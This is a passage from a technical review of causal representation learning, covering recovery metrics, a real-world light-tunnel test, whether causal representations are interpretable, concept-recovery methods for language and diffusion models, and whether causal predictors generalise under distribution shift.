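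This last requirement makes the model learn causal structure. The visitor ignores the weather, so the blind's new position $\tilde{b}$ is unrelated to the sunshine, $e_1$. But the noise value $\tilde{e}_2 = \tilde{b} - e_1$ is related to the sunshine, and the solution function can remove this relation only by adding $e_1$ back. Once it has learned to do so, the equation $\tilde{b} = e_1 + \tilde{e}_2$ shows that sunshine affects the blind. An extra penalty discourages the algorithm from choosing the same few targets for every pair.

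After training, researchers can find the graph by checking which noise values each solution function uses and then separating direct causes from indirect ones. They can also apply a standard algorithm for discovering causal graphs to the recovered variables, as in the results below. The first two columns show how well each method separated the true variables, from 0 to 1. The last two show the average number of mistakes in the graph. The comparison model uses the same pairs but assumes the hidden variables don't affect each other.

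| Simulated data | Separation, causal | Separation, comparison | Graph mistakes, causal | Graph mistakes, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two abstract variables | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Objects under a coloured spotlight | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0 | 1.67 |
| A robot arm and connected lights | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0 | 5.00 |

Both models identified the target of an intervention correctly in at least 96 per cent of cases, but the comparison model still failed to recover the underlying variables. This is good evidence that the causal assumptions matter.

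Brehmer and colleagues describe their setting as far from practical. Their algorithm worked reliably with up to about ten variables, but performed poorly when the lights could only be on or off rather than vary in brightness. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a different method for discrete variables. It recovered four hidden variables and the correct graph from 10,000 simulated images of balls, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels.

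### How to score a recovery

Researchers can directly check whether a method has recovered the true variables only if they know what those variables are, so most tests use simulated data. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis. The most common score was the mean correlation coefficient, used in 25 papers, which pairs each learned variable with a true one and averages the strength of their correlations. Nine papers relied on $R^2$, the share of the variation in a true variable that a fitted function can predict from the learned ones.

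Together, the rotated axes predict both true variables perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1, but each axis has a correlation of only 0.71 with either variable. The gap between the two scores is larger in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), which uses realistic simulated scenes from the *CausalVerse* benchmark (2025). In one test, a network trained to match each scene's history with the correct future scored 0.92 on $R^2$ and 0.36 on the mean correlation coefficient. It had captured most of the information about the causes without separating them.

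Correlations among the causes can also inflate a score. In the sunny room, the sunshine and the blind have a correlation of 0.71. An encoder that output the sunshine twice and left out the blind would still score 0.71 for the blind.

Yao and colleagues propose a stricter score, T-MEX. It uses a statistical test to check whether each learned variable is still related to each true variable after accounting for all the other true variables. The score is the number of test results that differ from the pattern a method is supposed to produce, so lower is better. The faulty encoder's variable for the blind would add two errors, because it is related to the sunshine and, once the sunshine is accounted for, unrelated to the blind. None of the 62 papers used T-MEX, which appeared only in 2025.

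### A test with real light

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a physical experiment whose causes they controlled. The experiment uses a light tunnel containing a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light, and two rotating polarisers, filters that block more or less light depending on their angles. A camera photographs the result, and other sensors measure the light, the lamp's electric current and the polarisers' angles.

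A computer chose the five settings (three colours and two angles) according to a structural causal model, so the researchers could satisfy each method's assumptions about the causes and the interventions. Real optics determined how the settings affected the measurements, and this was the only part the researchers did not design to fit the methods. To see how much this mattered, they also ran every method on a simulator that replaced the tunnel with simple formulas.

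The first method learns from several environments by training a network to distinguish between them. It recovered the settings from the simulated data but failed on the real data. Gamella and colleagues conclude that real optics violated the method's assumptions about the mixing function.

CITRIS, the method that needs a record of the interventions, failed on both. The researchers scored it on extra data in which the five settings varied independently, so correlations among the causes could not inflate the results.

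| $R^2$ for CITRIS | Ideal | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching variables, average | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Non-matching variables, highest | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The test was harder for CITRIS than its developers' own experiments. To choose the best version during training, the developers had used an additional measure that requires knowing the true causes. The researchers left it out of the test because people with a real problem would not know them.

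The third method compares several views of the same state, such as a photograph and a sensor reading. It is supposed to recover the information that two views share, though possibly with several causes mixed together. Surprisingly, it recovered the three colours from the photographs and the light measurements, even though different colour settings can give similar light measurements, which violates one of the method's assumptions. But it failed to recover the polarisers' angles from the photographs and the angle sensors, although each sensor measures one angle almost directly. A network with the same architecture could predict the angles from the photographs when the researchers trained it on the correct angles, so the photographs did contain that information.

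Gamella and colleagues give two possible reasons for such failures: the data may violate a method's assumptions, or training may not find the solution that the theory predicts. For the first method, the contrast between the tunnel and the simulator suggests that the data violated its assumptions. For the other two, they suspect both reasons, and they can't rule out a poor choice of architecture or too little data. They had searched widely for good settings, reproduced the methods' original experiments on artificial data and asked the developers for advice, so someone with less time and expertise would probably do no better.

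The researchers corrected the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, who had worked on the impossibility theorem, and others. The original abstract describes a system "where these methods are expected to work" and reports that they all fail. The corrected abstract drops that description and reports that none of the methods consistently recovers the causes. The correction also clarifies how far the tunnel meets the condition that different settings give different measurements.

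This weakens the test as evidence against the theory, since a guarantee doesn't apply when its conditions fail. It matters less for practical use, because the researchers knew every cause in the tunnel and still could not fully explain two of the three failures. A hospital or a climate scientist would know much less about the hidden causes in their own data.

Later studies have used the tunnel for easier problems that don't require finding the causes in photographs. *CDFM* (2026) infers a causal graph from variables that the tunnel's instruments have already measured, and *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how a light sensor responds to a change in the red light. Yao and colleagues did use raw videos, from real ecological experiments, to test whether learned variables support correct estimates of a treatment's effect. But a representation can pass such a test while some of its causes remain mixed.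 For example, researchers may need to adjust for several background variables at once to estimate the effect, and an invertible mixture of those variables works as well as the separate ones.

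## Are causal representations interpretable by design?

Some researchers present causal representation learning as a way to build interpretable models. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, contrast it with post-hoc explanation, which may misdescribe the original model. They say the field aims to build new interpretable networks "from the ground up". Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, call the field a prominent example of the effort to build "inherently interpretable" models. An earlier survey, *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), listed disentangled representation learning, which tries to give each hidden factor its own variable, among inherently interpretable models.

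The argument behind the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The method recovers the variables that generate the data.
2. People can name these variables and act on them.
3. The model makes its predictions through them.
4. People can therefore read how the model works and foresee how it will respond to changes.

### Recovered variables have no names

The first premise holds only if the data meet the method's assumptions, and the light-tunnel test showed that this is hard to ensure even when researchers know every cause. Even if the method recovered the variables perfectly, it would not determine their order or scale. A method trained on photographs of the sunny room might output three numbers for each image. Someone would still have to find out that the second number represents the blind's position, and whether a higher value means more open or more closed.

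Moran and Aragam accept that identifiability is not enough for interpretability. They ask first whether people can interpret a recovered variable at all, and then whether it corresponds to a concept that means something to them. Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data along the directions of greatest variation, produces well-defined variables that often have no clear interpretation. Measurements can sometimes help people interpret a hidden variable, though pixels are less helpful than genes. If a variable affects only genes with a known common function, biologists can name it after that function.

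There is also no formal definition of a "meaningful" variable. "Size", for example, can refer to the size of a physical object, a file or a population. Moran and Aragam report that researchers often use concept labels or other information from people to connect the variables to concepts, as in concept bottleneck models. In these cases people supply the meaning, and the causal theory guarantees only that each name can belong to one variable instead of a mixture.

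The true causes may not be human concepts. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a ripe apple. Most people don't understand the biological processes that make it look ripe, but nearly everyone understands redness, even though redness doesn't cause the apple's appearance. A model that used the true causes could therefore be harder to interpret than one that used "red".

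### The name transfer game

Marconato and colleagues treat the human as an outside observer. Hidden factors $G$ in the world produce an image. The machine turns the image into variables $M$, and a person turns the same image into her own concepts $H$, such as colour and shape. Her concepts are understandable by definition, but only to her. For example, a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation, but it would mean nothing to a patient. Communication works if the person can transfer the names of her concepts to the machine's variables without changing what the names mean.

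They describe this transfer as a game. The user has a knob for each concept and a display of the model's variables. She turns one knob, perhaps changing an object's colour but not its shape, and watches the display. If she can tell which variable responds and how, she gives it the name on the knob. In practice, researchers similarly feed the model labelled images and look for variables that match the labels.

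The game leads to a definition of alignment. Assume first that the person understands the relevant factors and can change each one separately. The machine's variables are aligned with them if each variable has the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big)$$

where $\pi(j)$ is the number of the single factor that variable $j$ stands for, $N_j$ is independent noise and $\mu_j$ is a function that meets two conditions:

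- **No mixing:** as long as its own factor stays the same, $M_j$ stays the same, whatever happens to the other factors.
- **Monotonicity:** as the factor rises, the average value of $M_j$ always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second makes alignment stricter. Imagine that the blind can take any position $b$ from 0 (open) to 10 (closed), and that three different machines each have a variable that depends on the blind alone:

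| Position of the blind | A: $20 - 2b$ | B: $(b-5)^2$ | C: halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

All three variables are disentangled, but only A is aligned. B has the same value for a nearly open blind and a nearly closed one. C keeps all the information, but a user would struggle to predict its value. As the blind moves from 4 to 6, the value falls from 9 to 1, and then it starts to rise again.

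The second condition is less of an obstacle for causal methods than this comparison suggests. Guarantees for continuous variables typically allow only smooth, invertible rescalings of each variable. Such a rescaling never repeats a value, so it must always rise or always fall. A method that meets such a guarantee would therefore rule out B and C. Successful recovery would align the machine's variables with the true factors, but the person's concepts could still differ from those factors.

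Alignment also gives causal methods an advantage in naming variables, because it can take far fewer labelled examples. If a person has 20 yes-or-no concepts, matching them to an unaligned representation might take $2^{20}$ labelled examples, or about a million, in the worst case. An aligned representation needs on the order of 20, because changing each concept once is enough to find its variable.

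Perfect alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. A user who is distracted or has too much information to take in can misread an explanation with well-named concepts. And a model that sorts ripe apples from unripe ones may need an accurate variable for "red" but not for "blue". Marconato and colleagues also distinguish alignment from faithfulness, since a set of concepts can match a person's vocabulary and still misrepresent the model's computation.

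### When one concept causes another

The game becomes harder if the factors affect each other, as when heating a piece of metal changes its colour. Marconato and colleagues imagine a machine with variables for the metal's temperature in Celsius, its temperature in Fahrenheit and its colour. Turning the temperature knob changes all three variables, but turning the colour knob changes only the colour variable. A user who knows that heat affects colour can still assign the right names, as long as not too many factors change at once.

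However, correct names are not enough to predict how the model will respond. The model's own causal graph may lack the arrow from temperature to colour. If the user then raises the model's temperature variable, expecting the colour to change, the colour variable stays the same, and the model represents hot metal with the colour of cold metal.

To rule this out, Marconato and colleagues require a form of causal abstraction, in which a change in the user's model of the world has the same effect as the matching change inside the machine. They also note that existing measures of alignment were unsuitable for concepts that affect each other, which are the concepts causal representation learning is supposed to handle.

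### The network before the variables

The third premise is that the model predicts through the recovered variables. Many causal methods don't make the predictions that a bank or hospital needs. Brehmer and colleagues' algorithm, for instance, learns to reconstruct images, so anyone who wants to predict something else has to train a second model on its variables. Designers can make this second model readable and give it only the recovered variables. If they also let it use other information from the image, they create a side channel like those in concept bottleneck models.

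Even if the last step is readable, the network that computes the variables is still a black box, as in a concept bottleneck model. An identifiability proof would show that the value for the blind tracks the blind under the assumed conditions, but not how the network calculated that value.

Causal representation models are only partly interpretable by design. The design can prevent variables from mixing, which a concept bottleneck model does not guarantee even with perfect labels. But people still have to name the variables, and they can read only the computation that comes after the variables.

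### Causal questions about finished models

Researchers also apply causal representation learning to models that are already trained. They treat a language model's activations, instead of pixels, as the raw data and look for the variables behind them. Because this analysis plays no part in training the model, it gives a post-hoc explanation, even if a proof shows that the variables are identifiable.

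Joshi and colleagues sort the questions that such explanations try to answer into the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. In their refusal example, probes give evidence about association, while ablation and patching give evidence about intervention. A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded.

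Evidence on one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. For example, a model might refuse 80 of 100 harmful prompts before an ablation and 60 after it. The ablation may have stopped 20 refusals and changed nothing else, or it may have stopped 40 and caused 20 new ones. The average effect, a second-rung quantity, is the same in both cases, but the effect on a particular prompt, a third-rung quantity, may differ.

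Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data, which seems too pessimistic for the simplest kind. A researcher can rerun a prompt with the same random numbers and one altered activation and see how the output changes, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Counterfactuals about concepts are much harder to verify because they raise the question of identifiability. To find out whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, the researcher must know which change in the activations corresponds to recognising harm and to nothing else.

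In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to claim more than the evidence supports. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. The figure depends on how they classify ordinary verbs. For example, they count "encodes" as a verb that can imply a counterfactual claim, which some writers may not intend.

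*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes many of the field's failures to evidence that fits more than one explanation. It recommends showing all the equally good explanations instead of reporting one as the answer. How far researchers need to narrow that set depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, a simple binary classifier can work even if its variables are linear mixtures of the real ones. Steering may only require separating a group of related concepts from the rest, while editing a piece of knowledge requires separating individual variables.

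### Sparse shift autoencoders

Ordinary sparse autoencoders have no general guarantee that each feature corresponds to one concept. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version with this guarantee under certain assumptions. It learns from the difference between a model's activations on two texts. For example, one pair is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves five concepts, but only three change, and the method needs no labels identifying which three.

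The method assumes that the activations $z$ are a linear function of the concept values $c$, so that $z = Ac$ for some matrix $A$. The differences then satisfy

$$\tilde{z} - z = A\,(\tilde{c} - c)$$

and every concept that stays the same drops out. The autoencoder estimates the concept changes from the difference in activations, and reconstructs that difference from them. A constraint limits how many concepts it may use per pair on average.

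This constraint is what separates the concepts. If sentiment and topic are the only concepts that vary, their sum and their difference would describe the activations equally well:

| Change in sentiment and topic | Same change as sum and difference | Nonzero numbers, true concepts | Nonzero numbers, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 and −2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 2 | 2 |

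If some pairs resemble the first two rows, the true concepts need fewer numbers, so the constraint favours them. If sentiment and topic always change together, as when every pair matches a cheerful text about sport with a gloomy one about politics, every pair resembles the third row. Both descriptions then need two numbers, and the method can't identify the right one.

The proof requires four conditions:

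1. The activations encode the concepts linearly.
2. The varying concepts have independent directions in the activations, so there can't be more of them than the activations have dimensions.
3. The changes in the data cover every direction in the space of varying concepts.
4. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, a change in every other concept. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

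The fourth condition is milder than it sounds. With three concepts, it holds if each pair changes two of them and all three combinations occur. A bigger practical problem is that the proof sets the constraint to the true average number of changed concepts, which nobody knows for real texts. In training, the researchers also limit the total size of the changes instead of their number, which is easier to optimise. They report that the method recovered concepts from several real datasets and language models. As with ordinary sparse autoencoders, recovering concepts does not show which of them affect the model's answers.

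### Recovering only the chosen concepts

A language model's activations may depend on too many variables to separate, so Rajendran and colleagues try to recover only the concepts of interest. They define a simple concept as a direction $a$ in the space of hidden variables $Z$, and its value for a given input as $a \cdot Z$. The method compares a general dataset with filtered versions of it, such as one that keeps only images of dark red objects, and requires no interventions.

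Recovering $n$ concepts this way typically takes $n + 2$ datasets. For five concepts in a space of 1,000 hidden dimensions, that means seven datasets, whereas Rajendran and colleagues estimate that standard causal methods would need about 1,000. The filters must still vary enough that, for any two concepts, one dataset filters for the first but not the second. This is another version of the requirement that sentiment and topic not always vary together.

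This approach makes naming much easier, because whoever filters the images for dark red objects already has a name for the concept. But it does so by giving up much of the original causal claim, since Rajendran and colleagues explicitly don't assume that the hidden variables are the true mechanism behind the data. People choose the concepts in advance, as in a concept bottleneck model, and the theory ensures that the data are varied enough to separate them.

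In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, the recovered values had an average correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. The researchers also used their ideas to steer a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model towards truthful answers. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, rose from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.8 per cent for the best existing steering method they tried. But steering also made the model's ordinary predictions worse, raising its loss from 2.16 to 2.61, compared with 2.41 for the existing method. This experiment provides little evidence about whether the theorem works in practice, because the researchers assumed that the model represented truthfulness as a direction.

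### Causal minimality in image generators

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) relies on causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. Kong, Xie and colleagues apply it to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In their theory, an abstract concept such as "bicycle" is an effect of its parts. Wheels, a frame and handlebars count as a bicycle only in the right arrangement, so knowing that the image shows a bicycle restricts how its parts can fit together.

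Simplicity here means having few connections between concepts. Kong and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, a sufficiently sparse model recovers every visual concept separately, up to reordering and an invertible rescaling. The main condition is that, for each part, some group of higher-level concepts must have only that part in common. "Wheel" would meet it if bicycles and cars shared wheels and nothing else. If knights and horses always appeared together in the data, the method would learn them as one concept.

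To test the idea, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the already trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 at three stages of noise removal. They then used a standard algorithm to find causal links between the features. In one resulting graph, a feature from the noisiest stage covered a cat's whole face, one from the middle stage covered the centre of the face, and others from the last stage covered the eyes and the mouth. Strengthening the whole-face feature changed the face and the fur, while strengthening the eye feature changed only the eyes.

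The researchers also used the features to control the model's output. When they suppressed the relevant feature on a set of prompts designed to produce nude images, the detection rate for nudity fell from 98.7 to 0.7 per cent. This is strong evidence of control but weaker evidence that they have found the true concepts, since suppressing a direction that mixes several concepts might remove nudity just as well. Their finding that changes at noisier stages affect more of the image also has a simpler explanation, which is that an early change has more remaining steps in which to spread.

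The experiment also fits the theorem only loosely. The theorem limits the number of connections between concepts, whereas the autoencoders limit how many features can be active at once. The theorem also requires the learned model to have no more connections than the true model, but the true number is unknown. Kong and colleagues varied the sparsity and found that too little made the graph dense and hard to interpret, while too much removed parts needed to explain the cat's face. This is a sensible way to choose a readable graph, but the chosen graph may not be the true one. They acknowledge that their guarantees need to be extended to cases where the assumptions fail.

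### Is every explanation causal?

In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues much more broadly that researchers disagree about explanations because they neglect the true causal model of the system, the standard that could settle the matter. The paper sorts the field's questions into six types, two each about the data, the model and individual decisions. They range from which factors generate the data to why a decision would have been different with another input.

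Two theorems support the claim. The first states that anyone with the true structural causal model can answer all six questions, and the second states that any other causal model gives a wrong answer to at least one. Both depend heavily on how Karimi sets up the problem. The paper defines an accurate and complete answer as whatever the true causal model predicts, so the first theorem is close to a restatement of the definition. The second theorem assumes that the six questions can tell any two causal models apart, which is nearly its conclusion.

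Karimi replies that the theorems describe an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers can approach but rarely reach. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can measure any classifier's errors on new data, but outside simulations they usually can't check a causal model's answers to counterfactual questions. Karimi also accepts that the proposal seems to replace one hard problem with another, but thinks it better to work on the hard problem openly than to keep producing methods that nobody can evaluate. Karimi allows that explanations based on correlations may be enough to detect patterns or biases when nobody intends to act on the system.

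A more basic difficulty is that having the true causal model isn't enough for an explanation. A trained network's weights and architecture already form a complete causal model of its computation, and anyone who has them can calculate the effect of any change to any unit. The bank's network still needs explaining. Karimi recognises that people can't follow billions of low-level variables, and that even a perfect causal model of pixels would be unhelpful until somebody translated it into concepts its audience understands.

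## Do causal predictors hold up under distribution shift?

A causal predictor is a model that predicts a target using only variables believed to cause it. Aside from their readability, these models appeal to many researchers, who expect them to keep working when the data change. A theorem supports this expectation, but only under strong assumptions. In the largest test on real tabular data, models that used every available feature did better than causal predictors.

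### The worst-case guarantee

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with three variables. They leave the variables abstract, but $x_1$ could be a patient's exposure to a virus, $y$ the severity of the illness and $x_2$ the patient's fever, each measured from its average:

$$x_1 := u_1, \qquad y := x_1 + u_y, \qquad x_2 := y + u_2$$

Suppose the noise terms $u_1$ and $u_y$ each have variance 10 and $u_2$ has variance 1. The best linear predictor of the illness is about $0.09x_1 + 0.91x_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.91. The causal predictor, $x_1$ alone, has an error of 10 because exposure is independent of $u_y$.

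Suppose a new hospital gives every patient a drug that holds $x_2$ at 0. The error of the predictor that uses fever rises to about 18, while the causal predictor's error stays at 10. If a broken thermometer showed 100 for everyone, the predictor that uses fever would have an error of about 8,300, and the causal predictor's would still be 10.

The same reasoning covers any number of features. Let $y = \theta \cdot x + \varepsilon$, where the weights $\theta$ are zero for every feature that is not a direct cause, and let a predictor use the weights $b$ instead. If an intervention sets the features to the values $a$, the predictor's error is

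$$\big((\theta - b)\cdot a\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

When $b$ differs from $\theta$ in any entry, some choice of $a$ makes the first term as large as you like. Only the causal weights keep the worst-case error finite. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the guarantee for other measures of error too. A domain is one source of data, such as a hospital or a group of people. The guarantee needs four assumptions:

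1. The features include every direct cause of the target. A missing cause becomes part of $\varepsilon$, so the error can change whenever that cause does.
2. The mechanism that produces the target stays the same, including its noise. (Arjovsky and colleagues let the amount of noise vary within a fixed range, which keeps the causal predictor's error finite but not constant.)
3. The new domain differs from the old ones only through interventions on the features.
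4. Those interventions can be arbitrarily large.

Designers also have to estimate $\theta$ correctly, and past data can mislead them if something hidden affects both the features and the target.

The fourth assumption matters because the theorem compares worst cases. If the new hospital's thermometers were merely less precise, the variance of $u_2$ would have to rise from 1 to 12 before the predictor that uses fever did as badly as the causal one. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features also gave the best accuracy only under a strong shift.

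### How large a shift it takes

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) simulates a simple case in which the better predictor depends on how much weight one feature keeps after the shift. In training, $y = x + r + \varepsilon$, where $x$, $r$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In use, the weight of $r$ changes from 1 to $s$, so that $y = x + s\,r + \varepsilon$. A model trained on both features predicts $x + r$ and has an expected squared error of $(s-1)^2 + 1$. A model that uses only $x$, which Machlanski and colleagues call the causal feature, has an error of $s^2 + 1$, which is lower only when $s < 1/2$.

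| $s$ in use | Error of $x + r$ | Error of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Leaving $r$ out improves predictions only if the relation between $r$ and the target loses more than half its strength, and it improves them greatly if the relation reverses.

But the simulation doesn't illustrate the theorem. Machlanski and colleagues call $r$ non-causal but put it on the right-hand side of the equation for $y$. If that equation is structural, $r$ is a direct cause of $y$ whose effect changes. The "causal" predictor then leaves out a cause, and the target's mechanism changes. This is why the error of $x$ varies with $s$, and why $x$ is by far the worse predictor at $s = 2$. The fever example fits the theorem better, because its unstable feature is an effect of the target.

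### Invariant risk minimization

Nobody can sort the pixels of a photograph into causes and effects, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which tries to learn a stable predictor by comparing several training environments. In their example, a network is trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most of the cows stand on grass. The network learns to recognise grass and fails on cows at the beach. But if 80 per cent of the cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90 per cent in another, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable.

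The illness example shows what the method looks for. When the variance of $u_1$ and $u_y$ rises from 10 to 20, the best weights for exposure and fever together change from 0.09 and 0.91 to 0.05 and 0.95. The best weight for exposure alone is 1 in both environments. IRM searches for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which one final predictor $w$ is the best choice in every environment at once:

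$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{where } w \text{ minimises } R^e(\,\cdot \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The condition contains an optimisation problem of its own for each environment, which makes training very hard. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

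The method multiplies every prediction by a number $w$, starting from $w = 1$. If a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would lower the error in some environment, the predictor is not the best one there, and the slope in the penalty is not zero. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much accuracy the designer will give up to remove such slopes.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, in which a network must sort red and green handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. According to *Fishr* (2021), a later paper on a related method, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that relies on shape can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. Colour matches the label for 90 per cent of the digits in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test data. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, produces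 a network that relies on colour and fails on the test data.

### Where the method fails

The penalty is weaker than the condition it replaces. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), and solved the problem exactly. In one version, shape matches the label 90 per cent of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 75 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in use. The table gives the loss, which is half the mean squared error.

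| Predictor | Training, 80% | Training, 75% | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero slope in every environment | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

On the changed data, the predictor that satisfies the weaker condition does worse than the one trained in the ordinary way. Kamath and colleagues prove that such failures can occur even with infinitely many training environments. In this example only the predictor's confidence is worse, because all three predictors still give the answer that shape suggests, and each is right 90 per cent of the time.

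IRM may also need more training environments than are available. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a guarantee for linear predictors that requires more training environments than spurious features, and photographs can contain many such features. The same paper reports that with too little data per environment, the penalty can be almost zero even though the predictor still varies across environments. Kamath and colleagues describe a result by Rosenfeld and others for environments that barely overlap. In that case, a predictor can nearly satisfy the penalty by memorising the training environments, but do no better on distant environments than one trained in the ordinary way.

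### Sixteen tests on real tables

Nastl and Hardt avoided the problem of learning a representation by choosing the features themselves. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are racial groups. Using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner, they sorted the features into overlapping groups:

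- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them. For diabetes, these are sex, education, marital status and former smoking.
- **Arguably causal** features include all the causal ones, plus others that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. Obesity and diet belong here, because people with diabetes often change their habits.
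- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of the target. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure and heart disease, for instance.

They trained ensembles of decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for distribution shift on each group of features and on all features together. They tuned every method on held-out data from the training domains only. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, they also tried IRM and four other causal methods. The main results come from 42,000 models.

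Models using all the features had the best accuracy on every task, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using the causal features came last. Causal predictors could still have lost less accuracy in the new domain, so Nastl and Hardt also measured the shift gap, which is accuracy on the new domain minus accuracy on the training domain. The gap is usually negative, and closer to zero is better. Models using all the features had a significantly better gap than causal predictors on seven tasks. Causal predictors had a clearly better gap only for hospital deaths, where they predicted the most common answer for everyone.

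The sizes of the feature groups limit what the comparison can show about causality. The causal groups are often tiny, with only five of 7,491 features in the hospital-death task, and on seven tasks the causal predictors did little more than give the most common answer. They may have lost because they had too little information, regardless of whether it was causal. The arguably causal groups are sometimes too large. For sepsis, the group contains 39 of the 40 features, so comparing it with the full set reveals little.

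The results for anti-causal features are harder to dismiss. Alone, these features predicted no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and they did extremely badly in the new domain on two of five tasks. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks, so features that predict poorly alone can still improve a model that uses others.

None of the special causal methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, either. Algorithms that search for causes rarely found any, and one identified weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is closer to a result.

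Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain their result. They removed or added single features and tried 500 random subsets per task. The only exceptions came from predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where accuracy in the new domain improved without the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether the student answers correctly, so these exceptions don't support causal selection.

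Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory. They conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in tables like these, and that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. They also explain why models that use all the features might predict best. If domains differ only in how often each kind of person occurs, and each kind has the same risk everywhere, then the best predictor in one domain is the best in all. They name tasks where causal methods may help, including predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, where patients with asthma would not get the treatment that made their risk look low.

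### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski and colleagues reply that the features labelled causal often had the least stable relation to the target. They looked at Nastl and Hardt's plots for the three datasets with the largest differences in accuracy, which concern income, public health insurance and voting. Place of birth and race counted as causal in the income data but shifted strongly between domains, as did age and two kinds of disability in the insurance data. Many features outside the causal groups hardly shifted at all. These stable features were available to a model with every feature but not to a causal predictor.

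They infer that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some features or lacked data on hidden causes. It is also possible that one feature's relation to the target shifted while the mechanism stayed the same. If income depends on education and experience in the same way everywhere, but educated people are younger in one region, education alone will predict income differently there. Only a model with all the causes would show the stable relation.

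In their reply, Machlanski and colleagues criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether features were stable before selecting them. This explains the result but doesn't weaken its practical lesson. A bank that expands into a new region has no outcomes from there to check, and features that were stable across its old regions may not be stable in the new one. If careful researchers with access to the literature can't identify a set of causes that behaves as the theorem requires, most organisations won't be able to either.

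Machlanski and colleagues add that non-causal relations, such as the one between an illness and its symptoms, can be stable enough for the domains people care about. Causal features may also contain so much measurement noise that they predict poorly.

### A hidden cause that changes

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the target. A small example shows how a confounder $u$ can make the true causal effect a bad guide. Let

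$$x := u + \text{noise}, \qquad y := x - 2u$$

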